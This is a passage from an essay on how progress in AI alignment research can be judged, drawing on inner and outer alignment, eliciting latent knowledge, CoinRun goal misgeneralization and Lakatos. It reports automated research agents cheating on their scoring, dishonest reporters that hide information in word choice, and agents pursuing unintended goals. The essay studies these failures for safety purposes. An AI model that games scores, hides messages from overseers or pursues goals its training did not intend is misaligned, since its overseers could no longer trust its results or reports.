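- *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives developers a reason to vary the colour of the doors in training, and to test an agent in mazes where the door and the red objects are in different places. These are real abilities, though someone could have thought of both without the term "inner alignment".
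- *Eliciting latent knowledge* helps people anticipate how a training method could fail, but it doesn't enable anyone to build an honest reporter.
- *The Hot Mess of AI* does best, because its readers can predict that longer reasoning will tend to go with a larger share of error from variance, and can reduce the variance by averaging answers. The experiments earn most of this credit, since the definition alone predicts nothing.

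Douglas doesn't think this standard is enough. On her account so far, a pathogen that targets one group of people or a new way to control what people think would count as scientific progress. So would a technique that made a model do exactly what its developers wanted, even if they used it to make the model lie convincingly to its users. Douglas concludes that people must also judge whether a new capacity is a good one to have. On this fuller account, alignment researchers can't establish progress merely by showing that they control their models better.

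### Nature reserves

In *The algorithmic turn in conservation biology*, Justus and Wakil (2021) apply a practical standard to a science with an explicitly ethical goal. Conservation biologists want to protect biodiversity, and Justus and Wakil think the field makes progress to the extent that it advances that goal.

In the 1970s, ecologists lacked data on where most species lived, so they turned to a theory about islands. They treated a patch of forest surrounded by cleared land as an island. The theory predicted that larger islands, and islands closer together, would hold more species. In 1975, Jared Diamond derived several principles for designing reserves from the theory. One was that a single large reserve is better than several small ones with the same total area.

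The theory relied on a formula for the number of species S in an area A,

S = kAᶻ,

where k and z are constants. Daniel Simberloff and Lawrence Abele pointed out that the formula doesn't support Diamond's principle by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 10 and z is 0.25. A reserve of 16 square kilometres then holds 20 species, and a reserve of 8 holds about 17. If two reserves of 8 have 10 species in common, together they hold 17 + 17 − 10 = 24, which is more than the large one. If they have 15 in common, they hold 19, which is fewer. To choose between the designs, conservationists need to know which species live where.

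In 1979, the geographer Jamie Kirkpatrick was deciding which public land in Tasmania to protect. He first scored each area by the species it contained, but found that some high-scoring areas contained almost the same species. He therefore chose the best area, assumed its species were now safe, and scored the remaining areas again. Suppose one area has species 1 to 5, another has species 1 to 4, and a third has species 6 and 7. If there is money to protect only two, scoring the areas only once leads to choosing the first two, which protects five species. Kirkpatrick's method leads to choosing the first and third, which protects seven. The state's policymakers acted on all seven recommendations he made this way.

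Later versions of the method showed how badly governments had chosen existing reserves, often picking land because it was useless for farming or mining. Two researchers calculated the area that reserves in western New South Wales would have to cover to include each of 128 kinds of landscape at least once. Starting from scratch would take 7,980 square kilometres, while keeping the state's 13 existing reserves and adding to them would take 11,503, or 44 per cent more. Justus and Wakil count this finding as progress too, because showing people that they have not reached a goal they thought they had reached can help them reach it.

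They disagree with Shan about the value of defining problems. In a science with an ethical goal, they write, defining problems is "at best, a positive prelude" to solving them. If research produced stimulating new questions but failed to protect any species, they would accept that it had advanced in some sense, but think the advance mattered much less than the failure.

However, the history that Justus and Wakil give shows how much progress can come from asking a better question. Diamond wanted to maximise the number of species that reserves would hold at equilibrium, regardless of which species they were. Kirkpatrick and his successors asked which areas would represent the existing species in the least land. Kirkpatrick also asked how much an area would add to what was already protected, rather than how valuable it was by itself. His method consists of little more than answering that question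 repeatedly. Justus and Wakil can reply that the new question mattered only because of the reserves it led to, but it would still have promoted a great deal of progress by their own standard, so calling it a "prelude" understates its importance.

The new question also came with an answer that people could work out with pencil and paper. The question in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is sharper than those in earlier work, but nobody has found a comparable way to answer it. The paper also does not closely resemble the study of New South Wales, which measured a shortfall in actual reserves, whereas Christiano and colleagues show that possible training methods could fail. A better parallel would be an experiment showing that a model its developers considered aligned was pursuing something else.

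Justus and Wakil also claim that what conservation biologists achieved doesn't count as progress on accounts based on knowledge or truth. This seems too strong, because the figures for New South Wales are knowledge about New South Wales, and Bird can count them as progress. In a footnote, Justus and Wakil allow that a less traditional version of his account might accommodate truths of the form "if you want to protect these species, choose those areas". Bird's difficulty is more that he has no obvious reason to value those truths above equally well-supported facts that don't help protect species, such as facts about the reserves' car parks.

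### Restatements that arrive late

In 2000, the biologist Edward Wilson called conservation biology "a discipline with a deadline", according to Discover's *the future of conservation*. Alignment may also have a deadline, if solving the problem is much less useful after developers deploy powerful systems than before.

A deadline matters particularly for restatements because they usually help only through later work. Mendel's paper went unrecognized for 35 years, and even the shorter gap between Wien's law and Planck's formula was seven years.

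Suppose again that solving some alignment problem is worth 100 units. A deep restatement would raise the chance of a solution by 3 percentage points, but the solution would take 10 years. A shallow one would raise the chance by 1 point, and the solution would take 2 years. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that powerful systems are more than 10 years away and an 80 per cent chance that they are more than 2 years away. With these invented numbers, the expected values are:

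| | Deep restatement | Shallow restatement |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 3 | 1 |
| Late solutions are worthless | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Late solutions keep half their value | 1.65 | 0.9 |

If late solutions are worthless, the deadline makes the shallow restatement the better choice. But a late solution might still have value, because people might be able to withdraw a dangerous system or use the solution for the next one. If late solutions keep half their value, the deep restatement is once again the better choice.

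One argument for slowing AI development is that it would give researchers more time, but it could also change which research they should do. Suppose slowing down raised the chance of a timely solution from 10 to 50 per cent for the deep restatement and from 80 to 95 per cent for the shallow one. Even if late solutions were worthless, the deep restatement would then be worth 1.5 units and the shallow one 0.95. A funder's view of conceptual work may therefore depend as much on forecasts about AI as on any theory of progress.

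### Practical success and cognitive progress

Defenders of the cognitive accounts can reply that knowledge gained too late to prevent a disaster is still knowledge. If, the day after one, researchers published a correct explanation of how training produces the wrong objective, people would understand trained systems better than before. Practical success can also come without understanding. If developers happened to train a system that does what everyone wants, but didn't know why it worked, the world would be better off, but nobody would have learned much about alignment.

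This reply is right that the two questions are separate, and defenders of the practical accounts partly accept it. Justus and Wakil concede that research can advance in some way without achieving its ethical goal. Douglas says that developing a good capacity doesn't guarantee that society will use it well. For example, an excellent plan for a nature reserve is still excellent if the government builds a mine on the site.

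But the separation is harder to maintain when people are deciding what to work on, and Dellsén tests an account of progress by whether it fits considered judgments about that choice. In alignment, those judgments depend heavily on whether a project might prevent harm. Someone could keep a cognitive account and give more weight to topics where ignorance is dangerous. A funder choosing between two papers that help readers understand trained systems would then have to consider the deadline, even though an editor asking only whether a paper provides that understanding could ignore it.

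### Progress without an aim

Kabir Bakshi, in *on scientific progress*, tries to explain progress without appealing to aims. Suppose someone training for a marathon runs 15 miles one week and 17 the next. We could measure her progress by how far short of the full distance she falls, which has dropped from 11.2 miles to 9.2, or by how much further she ran than the week before, which is 2 miles. Bakshi thinks philosophers should measure science in the second way, by how much it has improved on where it was. On his account, a development is progress for a group of scientists, in a given context, if and only if it improves their inquiry.

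Bakshi argues that an activity can have its own norms, which make some changes improvements even if the activity has no end point. He thinks long-distance running has such norms, and so does asking and answering questions. This is his reply to the objection that running an extra 2 miles is an improvement only because the runner wants to finish a marathon, and might be a waste of time for a sprinter. His reply is plausible where researchers agree on how to conduct an inquiry, but it helps less in alignment, where they disagree about whether theorems, experiments or usable safeguards should count most.

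Bakshi's account explains why scientists value methods so highly. About 80 of the 100 most cited scientific papers are purely about methods or techniques. Physicists, for example, use Feynman diagrams to simplify calculations about particles, and Frank Wilczek said the calculations behind his Nobel Prize would have been unthinkable without them. A sharper problem statement can also be a tool. If it helps researchers ask and answer questions, it improves their inquiry, so Bakshi can call it progress without asking whether it constitutes progress or only promotes it.

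Bakshi thinks the distinction between scientific progress and what merely promotes it is incoherent anyway. Peace tends to bring more money for research, so Robert E. Lee's defeat at Appomattox presumably promoted scientific progress. Counting everything that promotes progress as progress would absurdly include Lee's defeat, but excluding everything that merely promotes it would also exclude Feynman diagrams. Bird says new techniques are directly connected to the aim of science, while things like grants are only indirectly connected, but Bakshi replies that nobody has explained what "directly" means here.

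This shows that a great many things promote progress, but a very large category can still be coherent. Dellsén could say that the battle and the diagrams both promoted progress, but only the diagrams were a scientific achievement because only they came from scientific research. Bakshi's own account seems to have the same problem. Peace and money improve many inquiries, so he too needs a reason to deny that Lee's defeat was progress.

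Because Bakshi's account is relative to a group and a context, it easily handles the two traditions. The definition of an optimizer can improve the mathematicians' inquiry without improving the experimenters'. It is less clear what he should say about a restatement that improves an inquiry into how networks learn but comes too late to prevent the harm that prompted the inquiry. Bakshi allows the researchers' values to affect what counts as an improvement, so he could say that the restatement is less of an improvement for people who care about preventing that harm. He would then be judging their progress partly by a practical aim, even if he doesn't attribute that aim to science.

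## How can a useful restatement be told from a misleading one?

A restatement is easier to judge in hindsight, when one can see what researchers did with it and where it led them. *Risks from Learned Optimization* appeared in 2019 and *Eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021, so both have a history to examine. *The Hot Mess of AI*, from 2026, is too recent to judge this way.

### What became of outer and inner alignment

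Hubinger and colleagues argued that an agent could learn the wrong objective from a correct reward, but had no experiment to show it. Two years later, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that did. The best known plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

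Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In new conditions, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. If the agent got stuck or died in the new levels, that would be a capability failure instead. Goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

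The agent might have learned to move right or to head for the wall, and further experiments favoured the first explanation. The team also found that placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and this was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) tested a proposed remedy for the same failure, in which the agent kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards.

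The experiments also changed the concept. Hubinger and colleagues had defined inner alignment by an objective represented inside the system. Langosco and colleagues look only at behaviour, and compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes through a level. On one, the system is an agent pursuing some reward R. On the other, it is a "device" that follows some rule d without optimising anything. If η is how likely each reward or rule seemed beforehand, the two explanations give the path these probabilities:

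p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little reward in the new conditions and p_agent, the probability that an agent would behave as the system does, is on average higher than p_device, the same probability for a device. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only possible goals are the coin and the right-hand end, that each is equally likely beforehand, and that the system runs past the coin to the end. An agent whose goal is the coin would do this with probability 0.001, an agent whose goal is the end with probability 0.3, and a device with probability 0.001. Then p_agent is (0.001 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1505, about 150 times p_device. If the system is an agent, the chance that its goal is the right-hand end is 0.3/0.301, or 99.7 per cent.

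This definition doesn't require the system to search for anything, so the CoinRun agent can satisfy it whether or not it is a mesa-optimizer. The experiments therefore confirmed that what a system pursues can differ from what its training rewarded, but they didn't establish whether a search inside the system explains this. The agent's goal also wasn't simply to move right, because even when the coin had always been at the end in training, the agent missed it slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have.

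In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that splitting alignment into inner and outer problems had misdirected research. He criticized a three-step strategy: write down what people want as a training objective, train the system on it, and get the system to care only about that objective. Turner thought the first step was harder than the whole alignment problem, because the objective would have to remain safe while a very clever system looked for ways to exploit it. He also thought this step was unnecessary, because a training objective shapes what develops inside a network and can do this well without perfectly describing what anyone wants. A music teacher, for instance, can give a child a love of music without a marking scheme that no student could cheat.

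This is a good argument against the strategy, but one can accept the distinction between outer and inner alignment without adopting that strategy. Investigators can sort car crashes into those caused by the driver and those caused by the road without concluding that safety requires perfect drivers and perfect roads. A crash barrier helps in both cases, and better tools for seeing what a network is computing might likewise help with both kinds of alignment failure. Still, naming two parts of a problem encourages people to look for two separate solutions, so a restatement that is useful for diagnosing failures can be misleading as a plan of work.

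Researchers still use the distinction, though not all need it. Hägele and colleagues used a version of it in 2026 to divide bias into two parts. Leonard Dung, in an unreviewed manuscript, pairs inner alignment with goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning, but notes that people have questioned whether it is fruitful to split the challenge into inner and outer parts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) don't use the distinction. They list ten failures by what a model does, such as caving to a user's mistaken belief, without asking whether the fault lies in the reward or in what the model learned from it.

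### What became of eliciting latent knowledge

When the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for new ELK proposals, it described the problem in *Prizes for ELK proposals* as unsolved in the worst case. It received 197 proposals in the January and February after the ELK report appeared, and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem, as long as it survived the counterexamples listed so far. The judges then described what would break it.

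One family of proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But a dishonest reporter could vary its answers without being any more honest, by using the predictor's internal state as a random number to pick one of the situations that fit the video.

Other entrants therefore proposed rewarding answers that contain information useful to a second AI for some task. The judges replied that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. The second AI could take "The diamond is safe" and "Yes, it's safe" to mean different things.

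Sam Marks won a prize for a different idea, which was to penalise a reporter if its answers jump between nearly identical situations. Suppose that in a series of robberies, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera showing a film of the diamond, first in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody watching can see it, and the human simulator's answer jumps from "gone" to "safe". However, the predictor might store its beliefs as sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence would barely change the predictor's state but would greatly change what it represents, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

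The judges were surprised by how often entrants converged on approaches that the Center had already considered. This could mean that the problem statement was clear enough for strangers to reach the same ideas, or that the strategies and counterexamples in the report had steered everybody towards the same few ideas. The contest results can't show which explanation is right, because no comparison group worked from a different statement of the problem.

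The Alignment Research Center's main follow-up to ELK was work on another open problem, how to formalise what it calls the presumption of independence. The Center described this problem as central to its approach to ELK. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still gave ELK as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise, and chose other tasks partly for that reason. ELK has become a standard reference point, but its history contains nothing like the CoinRun experiment.

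### Neptune, Vulcan and the hollow cube

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists should judge a series of theories over time, not each theory alone. In his terms, a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members won't give up, surrounded by other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

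In the 1840s, Uranus wasn't following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. In effect, he replaced the question "Why does Uranus stray?" with "Where is the planet that is pulling it?" In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of the position he had calculated. Mercury also strayed slightly, and in 1859 Le Verrier restated that problem in the same way. Astronomers searched for decades for the supposed planet, which they called Vulcan, and some thought they had seen it, but it doesn't exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with general relativity.

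Before anyone had searched by telescope, the question about Mercury seemed as good as the question about Uranus, and perhaps better, because the method had already worked once. Lakatos accepted that his contrast between progressive and degenerating programmes was mainly useful for judging past research, since a programme can appear to degenerate for years and then recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that scientists can't use a standard with no time limit to decide when to give up on a programme.

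By this standard, research on goal misgeneralization has been progressive so far. Hubinger and colleagues described the failure before anyone had produced it, and Langosco and colleagues correctly expected more varied training levels to reduce it. Restating the failure in terms of behaviour instead of internal search came with new results. The change would have been degenerating if it had only allowed researchers to claim more successes.

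ELK is a worse fit, because the builder's strategies don't predict observations. Lakatos's work on mathematics suits it better. Euler's formula relates the corners V, edges E and faces F of a solid with flat faces:

V − E + F = 2.

Euler's formula says that a solid's vertices minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside has twice as many of each, so it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One could keep the formula by declaring that the hollow cube isn't a proper solid, which Lakatos called "monster-barring". He preferred to ask which step of a proof fails for the hollow cube. A well-known proof removes one face and stretches the remaining surface out flat, which is impossible with a hollow cube. A better version of the formula therefore covers only solids for which that step works. This version has fewer counterexamples, and the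 restriction also shows why the formula holds where it does.

The same contrast applies to changes in a statement of the alignment problem. Christiano and colleagues count only clear cases in which a model "knows" its answer is wrong. A builder who dismissed every awkward counterexample as unclear would be monster-barring. The contest also contains an example of the better response. After the random reporter showed that an answer can vary without carrying information, the next family of proposals required useful information instead.

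### Signs that can be checked earlier

A funder has to decide before it is clear whether a restatement was useful or misleading. Comparing these cases suggests four signs of a useful one, which can be at least partly checked soon after publication. The choice of signs is a judgment, and nobody has tested them on a large set of cases.

A restatement is more likely to be useful if it excludes a proposal that people had thought acceptable. The prize contest provides unusually good evidence that this happened with ELK. The random reporter was already a listed counterexample, yet several people evidently found strategies that it defeats tempting enough to enter. The best of these received honourable mentions instead of prizes for that reason.

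A useful restatement should also yield a test. The distinction between outer and inner alignment provides a simple one, which is to separate the rewarded thing from whatever accompanied it in training and see which the agent pursues. CoinRun existed in 2019, so a reader of the original paper could have run this test that year by moving the coin. ELK mostly provides tests by argument rather than experiment.

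Independent people should apply the restatement in the same way. Counting how often they agree isn't enough, because some agreement is luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two readers classify 20 failures as outer or inner, and agree on 16. If each reader calls half of the failures inner, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance, so κ = (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. If each calls 90 per cent of them inner, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and κ is slightly below zero. In the second case, the readers agree no more often than two people guessing at the same rates would.

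Researchers will probably sometimes disagree about whether a failure is outer or inner. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The team calls this goal misgeneralization only if the developers had wanted lines and not gems. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so one reader might blame what the agent learned and another might blame the developers for not specifying what they wanted. The judges of the ELK contest had a similar difficulty, and reported making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

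Finally, a restatement should still apply when the systems that researchers study change. The idea of a gap between rewarded and pursued goals has done so, since it applied to small game-playing agents as well as to the advanced systems that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. The narrower definition in terms of search may not continue to apply. ELK is designed to apply to new systems, because it assumes nothing about how the predictor works. But this also makes it hard to test, since a claim that rules out nothing about any particular system can't conflict with new ones.

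The imaginary definition of "Tuesday alignment" and the question about Mercury show what the signs miss:

| Restatement | Excludes an accepted proposal | Yields a test | People apply it alike | Survives new systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer and inner alignment | Yes, "just reward the right thing" | Yes | Partly | Yes in the broad sense, unclear for search |
| ELK | Yes | By argument | Partly | Yes, by design |
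| Error-incoherence | Not by itself | Yes | Yes, where answers are clearly right or wrong | The measure does, but the findings may not |
| "Tuesday alignment" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Which planet is pulling Mercury?" | Yes, changing Newton's laws | Yes | Yes | No, it worked only for Uranus |

"Tuesday alignment" has three of the four signs, so counting them would be a mistake. It lacks only the first, since nobody had proposed aligning systems on one day of the week. The question about Mercury also had three signs in 1859, and astronomers had to search to discover that it lacked the fourth. The signs therefore can't guarantee that a restatement is useful. But if it yields a clear test, researchers have a chance to find out that it is misleading, provided they accept the result.

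### Ammann's questions and Navaie's rules

Nora Ammann has written more directly than most about how alignment researchers could know they are making progress. In the introduction to her series, *Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment*, she asks what kind of problem alignment is and which research strategies look promising under which assumptions. She also promises to clarify the language people use to think about progress. One of her main concerns is that researchers want to know about systems that don't exist yet.

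Ammann distinguishes three ways around this: tinkering with current systems, reasoning about idealised agents, and studying intelligence in nature. The CoinRun experiments are tinkering, and ELK's worst-case reasoning is closer to reasoning about idealised agents. Hubinger and colleagues drew partly on nature when they compared training to evolution, which selects for having descendants but produced people who care about other things. Ammann treats the difference between removing confusion and solving problems as a separate question, so a sharper problem statement could come from any of the three. Her classification helps explain why ELK has been hard to check, since idealised cases offer fewer experiments, but it doesn't show which restatements are good.

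Keivan Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) proposes eight obligations for researchers, including reporting failures, commissioning hostile attempts to replicate major claims, and keeping a register of what remains uncertain. Navaie quotes Ammann as saying that her series "intentionally stops short of formal norm-setting", and says she covers preregistration and unfalsifiable claims. Ammann's introduction doesn't contain the quotation or discuss either topic. She planned to keep adding posts, so both the quotation and the discussion could come from a later one. Navaie is right, though, that the introduction lays down no rules.

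The code has lighter requirements for early conceptual work than for claims that could justify deploying a system. An exploratory paper need only label its conjectures, include a simple uncertainty register and disclose conflicts of interest. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a register entry such as "we don't know whether trained networks search" would have shown readers which part of the paper might turn out to be wrong. But these requirements concern honesty rather than value, so even a paper on "Tuesday alignment" could fully meet all three.

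Navaie's evidence also comes from areas of research that are not mainly concerned with restating the problem. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers on human feedback, red-teaming, robustness and the inner workings of networks, none had independent verification of its central claim (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 28 per cent). When a second coder scored three papers from a separate audit of eight, the two coders agreed on 83 per cent of 24 scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. So people can apply the code fairly consistently, at least in this small test. Navaie acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether papers with higher scores lead to better results.

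### Research that a machine can score

Telling useful restatements from misleading ones matters more if AI systems do much of the research, because they can pursue a badly chosen target very quickly. Chen and colleagues gave ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure to automated researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others proposed ways of training a small model, sharing their results as they went. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a run could last up to 48 hours.

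The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score measures how much of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect result the new method closes:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Suppose a method raises the score on one benchmark from 0.5 to 0.8 and on another from 0.6 to 0.7, but leaves a third at 0.8. It has closed 0.6, 0.25 and 0 of the distances to a perfect score of 1. The ordinary average of these fractions is 0.28, but Chen and colleagues multiply the three fractions and take the cube root, which gives 0. If the method also raised the third score to 0.9, closing half of that distance, the result would be 0.42. This scoring rewards methods that improve every measure. They also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

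For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not generalise, which suggests that a single number may not capture a whole problem.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

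The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could submit an idea but not test and revise it, whereas the agents revised theirs for hours. People at leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might have produced better ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved each score by 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high by luck alone.

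Some agents deliberately exploited the scoring. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its failure, and none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

Before the agents could start, someone had to turn each vague worry into something measurable. Chen and colleagues, for example, define deception as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. The agents' success depended on having ten such sharpened problem statements. If a definition or its benchmarks had missed the real danger, the agents would have spent up to 48 hours improving the wrong thing. *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Eliciting latent knowledge* contributed to this earlier stage of defining problems, which the experiment did not score.

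### Could a restatement have a score?

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to raise a number, and some resembles normal science, where experiments or formal proofs help settle disputes. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue about a result, at least when they have to judge it. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because people could check its mathematics and predictions. Carlsmith lists *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Eliciting latent knowledge* as examples of conceptual research.

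People can also evaluate research by how it was produced, as Shimi did when he used an author's name as a clue to what an alignment paper contributed. This is harder with an AI system, because its users may not know whether it is trying to state the problem accurately or to please them, perhaps with a neat but misleading distinction. According to Chen and colleagues, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly warns that automated research can be dangerous because people with flawed judgment will let its errors through.

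Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good at alignment research as top human experts without first making major conceptual advances, though he expects conceptual work to matter on the way to safe superintelligence. He suggests two ways to test whether people can evaluate conceptual work with AI help. One is to plant errors in arguments and see whether people find them. The other is to withhold known results from an AI system and see whether people can use the system to reach those results.

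His suggestions could be adapted to score a restatement. One group of researchers would read the restatement, and another would read an equally long text on the same topic. Both would then examine 20 designs for training an agent, each with a planted flaw. If the second group found 8 flaws and the first found 14, the restatement would have closed half of the gap between 8 and a perfect 20. Similarly, one could have asked readers of the 2019 paper to predict what the CoinRun agent would do when the coin moved.

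An automated researcher trying to raise this score would soon discover a shortcut, such as the advice "check whether the reward is always in the same place", which would expose the flaw in CoinRun without teaching anyone much about alignment. The test would therefore need some flaws of a different kind. Langosco and colleagues found one in an agent that used keys to open chests in a maze. They rewarded it only for opening chests and trained it where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Someone who had learned only the advice about location would miss this flaw, because finding it depends on the more general idea of looking for anything that went along with reward in training, including keys.

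Even with a good mixture of flaws, the score would reflect only failures the test's designers already knew about. Chen and colleagues have the same worry about their own agents, which have nothing to improve when a failure has no benchmark. A restatement is often most valuable when it draws attention to a failure nobody was looking for. Someone writing such a test in 2018 would probably have filled it with badly chosen rewards like the one in the boat race, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* might have scored close to zero.
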